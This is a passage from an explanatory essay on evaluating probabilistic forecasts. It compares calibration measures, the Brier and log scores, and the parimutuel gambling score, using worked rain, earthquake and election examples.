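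The Finnish forecasters gave a 10% chance of rain on 55 days, and it rained on only one of those days, or about 2%. These forecasts account for 12% of the miscalibration under the log score but 4% under the Brier score, because the Brier score depends on the difference between 10% and 2%, which is small, while the log score is more sensitive to their ratio.

Adapting work by Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg, Bröcker also defined one forecaster as better informed than another if the first could imitate the second by throwing information away or adding random noise. Frank is better informed than Ella because he could imitate her by ignoring which kind of day it was, while she could not imitate him. Under every strictly proper score, the better-informed forecaster has at least as much resolution as the other.

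Often neither forecaster has the information to reproduce the other's forecasts, and then the choice of score can decide which one ranks higher, even if both are calibrated. Suppose Iris can recognise 30% of days as certain to be dry. She gives a 0% chance of rain on those days and about 43% on the others. Frank has the better Brier score, 0.165 against 0.171, but Iris has the better log score, −0.478 against −0.506. The rankings differ because the two forecasters know different things, and the log score gives more credit than the Brier score for ruling rain out completely.

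### Rewarding calibration directly

A simple measure of calibration squares the gap between forecast and frequency in each group and averages the result over all the days. Lower scores are better. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that a calibration score is improper in the short run. The frequency of rain is easier to predict for a large group of days than for a small one, so forecasters paid according to this measure can improve their expected score by ignoring what they know about particular days.

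Suppose a month has ten days with a 60% chance of rain and twenty with a 15% chance, and Frank knows the chance for each day. If he reports these chances honestly, his expected calibration penalty is still 0.012, because the number of wet days in each group varies randomly. If he copies Ella and says 30% every day, the expected penalty falls to 0.0055. Over several years both penalties shrink towards zero, so the incentive to copy her becomes negligible.

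A forecaster can also misstate a forecast to improve the calibration of their earlier record. Suppose they have said 50% on nine days, and it rained on four of them. They are now 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow. If they say 50% again, the record will probably become five wet days out of ten, which matches the forecast exactly. If they say 90%, the 50% group stays slightly off, and the new 90% group contains only one day, so its frequency of rain can only be 0% or 100%. The expected calibration penalty over the ten days is 0.001 for saying 50% and 0.012 for saying 90%, the honest forecast. Under the log score, the forecaster has no reason to misstate the forecast, because the expected score for the day is −0.33 for saying 90% and −0.69 for saying 50%.

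*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a post by an employee of Metaculus, tried a different measure, which compares forecasters' actual Brier scores with the scores they should expect if their own probabilities are right. This helps to separate overconfidence from the difficulty of the questions, since overconfident forecasters score worse than their own forecasts imply. But the measure is also improper, as the post points out. Someone who says 50% to everything expects a Brier score of 0.25 and always gets it, even if they know nothing about the questions.

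### What a coherent forecaster expects

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a forecaster who issues a probability each day and learns the outcome before issuing the next. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the laws of probability, so no combination of bets the forecaster considers fair can guarantee them a loss. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must assign probability one to their forecasts being calibrated in the long run.

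The proof uses the fact that, by the forecaster's own beliefs, the expected error (the outcome minus the forecast) is zero each day, whatever happened before. Like winnings in a fair game, the errors have no tendency to build up in one direction, so their average approaches zero as the series grows. The same holds for any endless selection of days, as long as the forecaster could have picked each day using only what they knew when they made that day's forecast. For example, they could pick all the days on which they said about 30%, or all the days that followed a wet day.

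The theorem concerns what forecasters believe about themselves, and they may be wrong. In a comment on Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane gave the example of someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and sure of being calibrated, but their forecasts will soon fail. Since every coherent forecaster expects to pass the test, Seidenfeld concluded that long-run calibration gives no grounds for preferring one coherent opinion to another. An outsider with a record of the outcomes can judge better, because bad failures are good evidence against a forecaster's method.

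The theorem also makes it hard for forecasters to learn from such a failure. Suppose that each day someone names a temperature they think tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be above or below, and 80% of the maximums turn out to be above it. A coherent forecaster would see no reason to adopt the obvious remedy of naming higher temperatures, because they had already taken the whole record into account when choosing each one. By their own beliefs, the 80% was an extraordinary run of luck.

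Dawid found this unacceptable. He thought forecasters should treat their own probabilities as they would treat a statistical system, using them while they work and changing them when they fit the record poorly, even though doing so is incoherent. Kadane replied that no finite record contradicts a claim about the infinite long run. He also pointed out that the theorem assumes a forecaster who has listed in advance everything they might learn and how they would respond to it, which no human could do. Lad, in *The calibration question*, suggested that people with a bad record have to judge how much of it was due to bad luck and how much to ignorance. Kadane's second point seems to remove most of the difficulty. Real forecasters have not thought of everything, so they can learn something they had failed to consider from a long run of errors in one direction.

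Dawid's selections of days also make calibration a harder test. Ella is calibrated over all days, but on the days when Frank says 60%, it rains twice as often as she forecasts. Checking her calibration on many such selections would reveal gaps in her knowledge of the weather that checking it only over all days does not.

### Calibration without expertise

A forecaster can pass the ordinary test of calibration without even knowing how often it rains. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that some procedures guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather. These procedures have to involve some randomness. Otherwise, an opponent who controlled the weather could work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50%, and keep it dry the rest of the time. Every group of forecasts would then be badly wrong. If the forecaster chooses at random between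 nearby probabilities, the opponent can't predict which side of 50% the forecast will fall on.

In *Calibeating* (2022, revised March 2026), Foster and Hart conclude that people should test experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. Anyone can achieve calibration, but good resolution requires some knowledge of what distinguishes one day from another.

They also show that anyone who keeps a record can correct miscalibration along the way. Each time the forecaster gives a probability, the record keeper replaces it with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the forecaster gave the same probability. Someone who did this with Grace's forecasts would gradually learn to read her 80% as 60% and her 10% as 15%. In the long run, the corrected forecasts score better than the originals by the full miscalibration term, even if the weather follows no stable pattern. This takes many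 forecasts. If a forecaster uses ten different probabilities, the corrected Brier score after 10,000 days is within about 0.01 of the score from the best fixed correction for each probability, chosen in hindsight.

The same method works for the log score, with one change. If the first day in a group is dry, the frequency of rain is 0%, and using that as the next forecast would score minus infinity if it rained. Foster and Hart avoid this by starting each group with one imaginary day that counts as half wet and half dry. After one dry day, the replacement forecast is 25%.

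Grace is therefore more useful than Ella to anyone who has a long record of her forecasts. They can use the record to correct Grace's numbers, but Ella gives the same forecast every day, so correcting it can't help them tell wet days from dry ones. Without a record, readers have to use Grace's 80% uncorrected, and if she exaggerated as much as Henry, they would be better off using Ella's forecast.

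*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, last revised June 2026) examines how far these results depend on the Brier score. If forecasts are calibrated in the usual sense, meaning that their squared gaps shrink to zero, their miscalibration term also shrinks to zero under every bounded proper score. The method of beating another forecaster carries over less easily. The paper gives two calibrated sequences of forecasts, the second of which does at least as well as the first under the Brier score but worse under another proper score. The cause is a difference in resolution, as it was for Frank and Iris.

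The result about calibration doesn't cover the log score, because the log score has no lower limit. If someone forecasts a 0% chance of rain on each of 1,000 days and it rains on one of them, the squared gap between the forecast and the frequency of rain is one in a million. By the usual measure they are almost perfectly calibrated, but their log score is minus infinity. A forecaster can therefore be very well calibrated and still have made a ruinous error about a small probability. Checking whether small probabilities are right also takes a great many forecasts.

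### The calibration of a single forecast

Machete (2012), in *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts*, calls calibration a property of the forecasting system, which nobody can assess from one forecast. Suppose Frank forecasts a 60% chance of rain for Tuesday, and we treat Tuesday as a group of its own. If it rains, the frequency of rain is 100%, and his forecast is 40 percentage points too low. If it stays dry, the frequency is 0%, and his forecast is 60 points too high. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% could match the frequency in a group of one.

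We can still calculate a log score for Tuesday, which is ln 0.6 = −0.51 if it rains, but we learn nothing by splitting it. With one day in the record, the base rate is 100%, so uncertainty and resolution are both zero, and the whole 0.51 counts as miscalibration. The whole penalty also counts as miscalibration in a long record if the forecaster never uses the same probability twice. People who measure calibration therefore usually group similar forecasts, such as everything between 55% and 65%, and the result depends partly on the boundaries they choose.

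When people call the probability of a single event calibrated, they can reasonably mean that it came from a forecaster or method whose other forecasts are calibrated. If someone gives a treaty a 20% chance of ratification, and 41 of the 200 other events to which they gave 20% happened, their 20% is calibrated in this sense. The results for those 200 events support the treaty forecast only if the treaty is similar enough to them, which is harder to judge for an event without precedent. If the forecasts come from many people who each made one, calibration describes the group and not any of its members.

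In this sense, an event can have more than one calibrated probability. Frank and Ella are both perfectly calibrated, but one Tuesday Frank gives a 60% chance of rain and Ella gives 30%. We can't use their records to call one number calibrated and the other not, although their average log scores show that Frank usually knows more. Each forecast's log score for Tuesday depends only on whether it rains that day. If it rains, Frank scores −0.51 and Ella −1.20. If it stays dry, Ella does better, with −0.36 to Frank's −0.92, even though she knows less about the weather.

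## How should forecasts of rare events be scored?

The Brier score depends on differences between probabilities and the log score on their ratios, so the two scores can differ greatly on forecasts of rare events. Every reasonable forecast of a rare event is close to zero, so the differences between forecasts are tiny, but one forecast can still be a hundred times another.

Suppose one forecaster gives an earthquake a chance of 1 in 1,000 and another gives it 1 in 100,000. If the earthquake happens, their log scores are −6.9 and −11.5, a gap of 4.6 nats. Their Brier scores are 0.99800 and 0.99998, a gap of about 0.002. Brier scores for forecasts of 50% and 50.2% would differ by about the same amount if the event happened.

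Whether that gap should count depends on how people use the forecasts. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test ten times as likely to come up positive for those who have it. After a positive result, someone who started with an estimate of 0.1% would raise it to about 1%, while someone who started with 0.001% would reach only 0.01%. After three independent positive tests, the first person would put the chance at 50% and the second at 1%, and they would probably make different decisions about treatment.

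### Expected scores near zero

When the true chance is 1 in 1,000, forecasts of zero and of 2 in 1,000 are both off by 1 in 1,000, so they have the same expected Brier score. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) points out that a forecast of zero therefore has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 2 in 1,000. Under the log score, a forecast of zero for anything that can happen has an expected score of minus infinity, the worst possible.

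The table shows the expected loss in score for several forecasts over a million cases, compared with forecasting the true chance of 1 in 1,000 every time.

| Forecast | Expected loss, log score (nats) | Expected loss, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1.00 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,616 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,403 | 0.81 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 in 1,000 | 307 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 100 | 6,738 | 81 |

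Under the Brier score, it makes almost no difference whether a forecaster says 1 in 100,000 or calls the event impossible. The log score separates those two forecasts, but it doesn't generally favour high numbers. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of 1 in 100 is ten times too high, but it loses more on average than a forecast of 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times too low. Compared with a forecast of the true probability, the forecast of 1 in 100 loses about 0.009 nats each time the event doesn't happen. Over 1,000 cases, about 999 of these small losses add up to more than the forecast gains from the one time the event is expected to occur.

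MacKay compares scoring rules by how heavily they penalise a small error at each true probability p. The Brier score penalises an error of size d by d², whatever the value of p. The log score penalises it by about d²/(2p(1 − p)), so the penalty for the same small error is 250 times as large near 1 in 1,000 as it is near 50%.

### Ranking earthquake forecasts

Serafini and colleagues examined how well scoring rules pick out the better of several earthquake models. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international research group, runs experiments in which scientists submit forecasts of future earthquakes. A typical experiment divides a region into squares 0.1 degrees on each side and magnitudes into steps of 0.1. For each combination of square and magnitude step, called a bin, a model gives an expected number of earthquakes, often over five years. The organisers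 convert this number into the probability of at least one earthquake.

The models don't always cover the same bins. In a Californian experiment, some covered the whole state and others only the south. Some researchers also worried that a few surprising earthquakes could dominate a comparison because log scores have no lower limit. Jiancang Zhuang and J. Douglas Zechar developed the parimutuel gambling score to deal with such problems, and the Collaboratory used it to rank models.

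The score works like a betting pool. In each bin, every forecaster with a forecast stakes one unit, putting a share pᵢ on "earthquake" and the rest on "no earthquake". Those who backed what happened divide the whole pool in proportion to their stakes. If the average forecast is p̄, forecaster i makes a profit of

pᵢ/p̄ − 1 if there is an earthquake, and (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p̄) − 1 if there is not.

If the true chance is p*, the expected profit is

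(pᵢ − p̄)(p* − p̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

When the average forecast is too high, forecasters can expect to profit by forecasting below it, and they have no reason to stop at the true chance. Suppose the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and three forecasters say 0, 1 in 1,000 and 3 in 1,000. The average is 1.33 in 1,000. The forecaster who says zero has an expected profit of 0.00033 per bin, four times that of the one who gives the true chance.

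The problem grows with the number of forecasters. Suppose the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and the other forecasts average half that. With three forecasters in the pool, any forecast between 1 and 2 in 1,000 beats the correct one, and with twenty the upper limit rises to 10.5 in 1,000. Serafini and colleagues warn that a model chosen this way could lead officials to raise needless alarms or give false reassurance.

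With only two forecasters, the first forecaster's expected profit is proportional to (p₂ − p*)² − (p₁ − p*)², the difference between their expected Brier scores. The forecaster closer to the true chance therefore has the higher expected profit. But some researchers had played each model separately against the same reference model and compared the profits, which brings the bias back. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and the reference forecast is 4 in 1,000, a model that gives zero has a higher expected profit than one that gives the true chance.

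The payout pᵢ/p̄ is what Kelly's bettor would get from a bookmaker whose probabilities were the pool's average. The gambling score adds up the profits, so it encourages exaggeration for the same reason as the linear score. Adding up the logarithms of the payouts would rank the forecasters exactly as the log score does, because it would subtract the same amount, ln p̄, from the score of everyone in a bin.

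Serafini and colleagues then calculated how often each score could identify the better model. In their simplest test, all 10,000 bins have the same chance of an earthquake. Model A gives each bin a chance of 1 in 1,000, and model B gives it 1 in 3,000. The score difference depends only on how many bins have an earthquake. They used that count to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true chance, then converted it into an interval for the expected score difference. They ranked one model above the other only if this second interval excluded zero.

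For example, 12 bins with earthquakes give an interval for the true chance from 6.2 to 21 in 10,000. The two models have equal expected log scores at a true chance of about 6.1 in 10,000, which is below the interval, and equal expected Brier scores at about 6.7, which is inside it. Twelve bins with earthquakes are therefore enough to rank A first by log score, but ranking it first by Brier score takes 13.

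| Correct model | Score | A ranked first | B ranked first | No ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Log | 30% | 0.05% | 70% |
| A | Brier | 21% | 0.05% | 79% |
| A | Gambling, against a reference of 5 in 1,000 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| B | Log | 0% | 15% | 85% |
| B | Brier | 0% | 15% | 85% |

The gambling score ranked the wrong model first in a third of cases and almost never ranked the right one first. The two proper scores seldom ranked the models wrongly but usually couldn't rank them at all, even though A's probability was three times B's.

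A more realistic test used a published earthquake map of Italy, which gave each of 8,993 squares a probability of at least one earthquake of magnitude 4.95 or more between 2010 and 2014. Serafini and colleagues treated these probabilities as true and compared the map with copies in which they had multiplied every probability by the same number. The Brier score ranked a copy with a thousandth of the true probabilities above one with four times the true probabilities. The log score ranked them in the opposite order.

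The confidence intervals were less reliable in this test because they were calculated as if average score differences followed a bell curve. The 95% intervals for the log score contained the true value 88% to 96% of the time. Those for the Brier score were too narrow for some comparisons and too wide for others. The calculations also treated the bins as independent, but real earthquakes cluster, so a real record of the same size would probably contain less information.

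Serafini and colleagues advise against the gambling score when there are more than two forecasts, and recommend the Brier or log score instead. They suggest that the log score may suit alarm systems, where an overconfident forecaster could put lives at risk. Their argument that average Brier scores allow comparisons between models that cover different bins is less convincing. A perfect forecaster in a region where each bin has a 1 in 100 chance of an earthquake expects a Brier score of 0.0099. In a quieter region, where the chance is 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who exaggerates it tenfold expects 0.0011. The second score is lower, and therefore better, only because the region has fewer earthquakes. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from sets of events with different frequencies.

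### How many cases are needed?

A simple formula gives the number of cases needed before the better forecaster is likely to be ahead. Let D be the average amount by which their score beats their rival's on each case, and s the standard deviation of that difference. After N independent cases, the expected lead is ND, and its standard deviation is s√N. If the total roughly follows a bell curve, the better forecaster is ahead with 95% probability when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

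ND = 1.645 s√N, so N = (1.645 s/D)².

Suppose the true chance of an event is 1 in 1,000, and one forecaster says 1 in 1,000 while a rival says 2 in 1,000. The better forecaster scores 0.693 nats less than the rival when the event happens and 0.0010 nats more when it doesn't. The better forecaster's average gain, D, equals the relative entropy, which is 0.000307 nats per case, and s is 0.0219. The formula gives about 14,000 cases, in which the event should happen about 14 times.

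An exact calculation gives a consistent result. After 14,000 cases, the better forecaster is ahead if the event has happened 20 times or fewer, which has a probability of 95%. At one forecast a day, 14,000 cases would take 38 years. A twofold disagreement about a common event takes far fewer cases to settle. If the true chance of rain is 30% and a rival says 60%, the formula gives about 26 days.

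The next table gives the number of cases needed against other rivals when the true chance is still 1 in 1,000.

| Rival's forecast | Cases needed, log score | Cases needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,300 | 13,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 35,000 | 43,000 |
| 1.1 in 1,000 | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| 2 in 1,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 |

The log score needs fewer cases than the Brier score to distinguish an accurate forecaster from a rival whose forecasts are too low, but more cases when the rival doubles the true chance. If each forecaster always gives the same forecast, both scores depend only on how often the event has happened, but the frequency at which the forecasters tie differs between the scores. When the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and the rival says 2 in 1,000, they tie at 1.44 occurrences per 1,000 cases under the log score and 1.5 under the Brier score.

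When forecasts vary from case to case, there is a stronger argument for the log score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) bases it on a theorem by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Suppose one of two forecasts is exactly right. Among all tests with the same risk of rejecting the first forecast when it is right, the likelihood ratio test is the most likely to reject it when the second is right. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the difference in total log score, so no test based on another score can do better with the same data. The theorem doesn't cover the more usual situation in which both forecasts are wrong.

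### When one surprise decides a ranking

The log score's sensitivity to small probabilities is also the main objection to it. Frank's rain forecasts gained him an average of 0.105 nats a day over Ella. Suppose they also forecast hail, and one day Frank gives it a chance of 1 in a million while Ella gives it 1 in 100. If it hails, Frank loses 9.2 nats to her, about as much as he gained in three months of forecasting rain. If he had given hail a probability of zero, his loss would be infinite and he could never catch up.

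Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, called the log score hypersensitive because small differences between very small probabilities affect it so much. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event with a 1 in a billion chance has an expected log score of minus infinity, even though the error will hardly ever matter. Selten thought such a mistake should be forgivable.

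A related complaint is that the log score penalizes errors of equal size differently. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that if two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the less confident one has the better expected log score, unless the true probability is 50%. If the true chance is 2 in 1,000, forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 3 in 1,000 are equally wrong under the Brier score. Under the log score, the lower forecast loses 387 nats over a million cases and the higher one loses 190. Even a forecast of 3.4 in 1,000, which is further from the truth, does better than 1 in 1,000.

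This apparent bias towards caution depends on measuring errors by subtraction, and it reverses if we measure them by ratios. When the true chance is 2 in 1,000, a forecast of double that chance loses about 615 nats over a million cases, compared with 387 for a forecast of half that chance. People often think about rare events in ratios, as when they say that one activity is ten times as dangerous as another.

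MacKay defends the infinite penalty by comparing the forecaster to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. A forecaster can avoid the penalty by saying 1 in a million instead of zero, which loses only a millionth of a nat each time the event doesn't happen, or 0.01 nats over 10,000 forecasts. Another reason never to say zero about something that could happen is that, by the rules of probability, someone who starts at zero must stay there whatever evidence they see. Statisticians call this advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish army to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

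These replies address forecasts of exactly zero but not Frank's forecast of 1 in a million. For that case, defenders of the log score can say that a surprise is strong evidence. Ella gave hail 10,000 times the probability that Frank did, so when it hails, the evidence favours her forecast over his by 10,000 to 1.

I find this convincing for the hail forecasts but less so for a general ranking of Frank and Ella. We can learn a lot from the hailstorm about who was better at judging the chance of hail, but very little about who is better at forecasting rain. A combined total hides this difference, so it is better to publish separate totals for rain and hail, as long as the organisers choose the categories before they know the outcomes.

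The threat of an enormous penalty may also make risk-averse forecasters report probabilities that differ from their beliefs. Bickel studied this using a standard model of risk aversion, with the scores scaled so that a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a certain, correct forecast scores 1. Over a wide range of beliefs, the log score distorted reports less than the Brier score did. For a forecaster willing to take fairly large risks relative to those stakes, the biggest distortion was about 3 percentage points.

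However, Bickel found that the log score loses this advantage when beliefs are close to 0 or 1. By the same formula, that forecaster would report a belief of 1 in 1,000 as about 2.4 in 1,000 under the log score, but only 1.5 in 1,000 under the Brier score. The log score may therefore lead people who dislike risk to exaggerate the chances of rare events somewhat, though smaller stakes would reduce this effect.

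MacKay describes a version of the log score for paying an earthquake forecaster. A forecaster who gives probability q receives 1 − q for each period, plus ln q, which is negative, if an earthquake happens. If they believe the chance is p, their expected payment is p ln q + 1 − q, which is highest when q = p. A forecaster who usually says 1 in a million gets almost the full payment in quiet periods. Raising the forecast to 1 in 10 costs them a tenth of that payment but reduces the penalty for an earthquake from 13.8 to 2.3. For small probabilities, this is almost the ordinary log score plus one, so the forecaster normally earns money instead of only being fined.

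### Caps and floors

Forecasting sites usually prevent infinite penalties by limiting forecasts. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site restricts forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%. It converts the log score to a scale on which a forecast of 50% scores 0, a perfect forecast would score 100, and the worst allowed forecast scores −897. For questions about quantities, the site adds a small, constant density to every forecast, so that no forecast gives zero density to the actual outcome.

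People whose beliefs fall within the permitted range still do best by reporting them. Someone who thinks the chance is below 0.1% does best by reporting 0.1%, the closest permitted value. If they believe the chance is 1 in 100,000, this limit worsens their expected score by only 0.0009 nats per question.

But with the cap, nobody can test forecasts beyond it. People who believe the chance is 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion all enter 0.1% and get the same score whatever happens, so a reader can't tell which of these they believe. If none of 10,000 events at the cap happened, this would be good evidence that their average chance was below 0.1%, but people who had thought so would score no better than people who had believed 0.1%.

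Limiting the penalty instead of the forecasts makes the scoring rule improper, because some people can then expect a better score from a dishonest report. Suppose organisers allow forecasts of zero but never give a score below −6.9, the score for saying 1 in 1,000 when the event happens. Someone who believes the chance is 2 in 1,000 expects a score of −0.0144 if they report it honestly. If they say zero, they score 0 when the event doesn't happen and −6.9 when it does, so they expect −0.0138. Zero is the best report for anyone who believes the chance is below about 2.7 in 1,000. Limiting the forecasts keeps the rule proper as long as people's beliefs are within the limits.

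Organisers can sometimes avoid the cap by asking about a longer period or a larger area. An event with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each day has about a 3.6% chance of happening within ten years. Forecasters who disagree about the daily chance will then give visibly different answers, although the organisers have to wait longer for the result.

### Judging forecasts only after a disaster

In April 2009, an earthquake killed 309 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila. Three years later, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court confirmed the scientists' acquittal in 2015. Serafini and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the days before the earthquake, the chance of a large shock nearby was around 1 in 1,000. If that estimate was correct, no large shock would follow 999 in 1,000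 similar forecasts, and those cases would not lead to trials or news coverage.

If people examine forecasts only after a disaster, the forecasters who always predict one will look best. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. For a yes-or-no event, a forecast with probability q scores ln q when the event happens. If only those scores are calculated, the best report is 100%, whatever the forecaster believes.

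The same problem arises in a milder form if cases without a disaster count for less. Suppose organisers multiply the log score by w when the event happens and leave it unchanged otherwise. A forecaster who believes the chance is p then gets the best expected score by reporting wp/(wp + 1 − p). If w is 1,000, a forecaster who believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 gets the best expected score by reporting about 50%.

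Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated observations of a quantity that is hard to predict. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance about each observation, and another knew only the overall distribution. An "extremist" had the same information as the first but shifted every forecast upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the quantity.

| Forecaster | Average log score, all cases | Average log score, highest 5% of observations |
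|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | −1.22 | −2.30 |
| Knows only the overall distribution | −1.42 | −3.03 |
| Extremist | −5.90 | −1.88 |

The extremist did by far the worst over all cases but the best among the highest observations. This effect depends on how predictable the quantity is. When the simulated forecasters had much better information, the fully informed forecaster did best even among the highest observations.

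Sorting cases by outcome can also make a good forecaster look biased. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) discusses a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then checks whether its forecasts had predicted such high demand. Even calibrated forecasts tend to look too low on days when demand was extremely high. Similarly, Frank is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts averaged only 45% on the days when it rained, because some of the rain fell on days when he had correctly given it a 15% chance.

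Sorting cases by forecast instead is safe. We can check how often it rained when Frank said 60%, because we choose those days by a forecast he made before he knew the weather. If we care most about extreme values, we can also use a proper score designed for them. One such rule scores the full forecast density when the outcome is extreme. When it isn't, the rule scores only the total probability that the forecaster gave to outcomes that are not extreme. In the simulation, this rule put the fully informed forecaster first again and the extremist last. For a yes-or-no disaster, the rule is the log score applied to every case.

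The way a question closes can create the same incentive. Suppose a site asks whether something will happen this year, closes the question as soon as it does, and averages each person's score over the days until then. An early forecast counts for much more if the event happens quickly, so people can gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecast later. Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of being fired this week and, if not, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. Under this rule, Alex expects a score of 36 for honest forecasts and 68 for saying 99% in the first week. Metaculus therefore averages over the whole year and scores the time after an early closure as zero. Honest forecasts then have an expected score of 56, compared with 48 for the exaggerated forecast.

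Conversely, if people score forecasts only when no disaster has happened, forecasters get the best score by reporting a probability of zero. This is a particular problem for forecasts of human extinction, because people can score them only if extinction has not happened.

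## What can one unrepeated event show about a forecast?

We can calculate a log score from one forecast and one outcome. We don't need to know how often similar events happen, so the formula applies equally to the first Moon landing and to rain on a Tuesday.

Suppose that at the start of 2015, during the Greek debt crisis, Julia gave a 20% chance that Greece would leave the euro that year and Karl gave 2%. No country had ever left, so neither could look up a frequency. If Greece had left, Julia would have scored ln 0.2 = −1.61 and Karl ln 0.02 = −3.91. The difference, 2.30, is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, which is 10 because Julia gave the outcome ten times the probability Karl did.

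Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, uses the same ratio. Suppose a reader is unsure whether to rely on Julia's assessment or Karl's, and treats them as the only two candidates. Then

new odds on Julia = old odds on Julia × (Julia's probability for what happened ÷ Karl's probability for what happened).

The reader gets the new log odds by adding the difference in log scores to the old log odds. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) proves that logarithms are the only continuous functions that turn likelihood ratios into additive evidence. If Greece leaves, the Brier scores differ by 0.32, but the reader can't use that number to revise the odds.

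| Outcome | Julia's log score | Karl's log score | Likelihood ratio | Trust in Julia, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece leaves | −1.61 | −3.91 | 10 to 1 for Julia | 91% |
| Greece stays | −0.22 | −0.02 | 1.2 to 1 for Karl | 45% |

Greece stayed, so the reader should have favoured Karl slightly more. It would take twelve unrelated questions, each with the same two forecasts and no event, to move the odds 10 to 1 in Karl's favour.

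The two possible movements balance, so this is not a bias towards high forecasts. A reader who trusts Julia and Karl equally thinks there is an 11% chance that Greece will leave, and so expects an 11% chance of a large move towards Julia and an 89% chance of a small move towards Karl. Weighted by these chances, the average of the two results is exactly 50%. One outcome can also easily favour the wrong person. If Julia's 20% is correct, she still has an 80% chance of scoring worse than Karl.

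The 2016 US presidential election is a real example. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Crane and Martin, 2017) lists four forecasts from the morning of the vote. FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning, the New York Times 91%, the Huffington Post 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%. Donald Trump won. A reader who had trusted the four equally before the result should then have put 70% of their trust in FiveThirtyEight, 22.5% in the Times, 5% in the Huffington Post and 2.5% in Princeton. If Clinton had won, the shares would have ranged only from 20% for FiveThirtyEight to 27.5% for Princeton.

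Before the vote, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg proposed that forecasters publish a probability for every possible combination of state results, and that the best forecaster would be the one who gave the highest probability to the actual combination. Bunn (2016), in *Ranking the election forecasters*, pointed out that all these probabilities would be tiny and that only the ratios between forecasters matter. If one forecaster gave the actual map 0.8% and another gave it 0.0000005%, the first clearly wins. If the other gave it 0.5%, the ratio is 1.6 to 1, and readers should keep roughly the opinion they started with. Bunn expected the real forecasts to be similar, in which case no analysis of the result could show who was better.

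### The forecaster, the method and the number

The likelihood ratio between Julia and Karl does not directly show whether a forecaster is good, a method is sound, or a forecast probability was right, though people who look at a single score may want to know these things.

A single outcome is only weak evidence about Julia's skill. Suppose that when good forecasters say 20%, the event happens 20% of the time, and that when poor ones say 20%, it happens 40% of the time. If Greece leaves, the odds that Julia is a poor forecaster double. If Greece stays, the odds that she is a good one rise by about a third. Greece leaving would therefore give her a 10 to 1 advantage over Karl, but it would also be weak evidence that her probabilities are too low.

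A forecasting method is no easier to judge from one event. A pundit who had ignored the polls in 2016 and given Trump a 50% chance would have scored better than all four published forecasts, with a probability 1.8 times FiveThirtyEight's. A bad score also doesn't show which part of a method was faulty. Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium blamed the state polls, but Crane and Martin reply that it was the modeller's job to understand the errors in the polls. They argue that people should judge an analysis before the outcome, by asking whether the data are relevant, whether the model allows for the ways the data could be misleading, and whether it is clear what the resulting number means.

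A single yes-or-no outcome can't show that 20% was the right forecast, because the best score always goes to a forecast of 0% or 100%. If Greece leaves, a forecast of 21% beats one of 20% by 1.05 to 1. One outcome can be strong evidence against a probability close to zero, but it can hardly support one. If Karl had said 1 in a million and Greece had left, the ratio in Julia's favour would have been 200,000 to 1. But if Greece stays, a forecast of 1 in a million beats one of 2% by only 1.02 to 1.

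### How many elections would it take?

Some events recur so seldom that past results hardly help in comparing forecasters. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how many presidential elections it would take to show that one forecaster is better than another. To make the task as easy as possible, they assumed that each forecaster's skill never changes, that elections are independent, and that political conditions stay the same for thousands of years.

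Their simplest calculation counts correctly called winners. It compares a forecaster who is right 75% of the time, which was FiveThirtyEight's record over four elections, with a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead and a 12.5% chance of being behind; otherwise they are level. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A forecaster who is right 85% of the time needs 12 elections, and one who is right 55% of the time needs 559.

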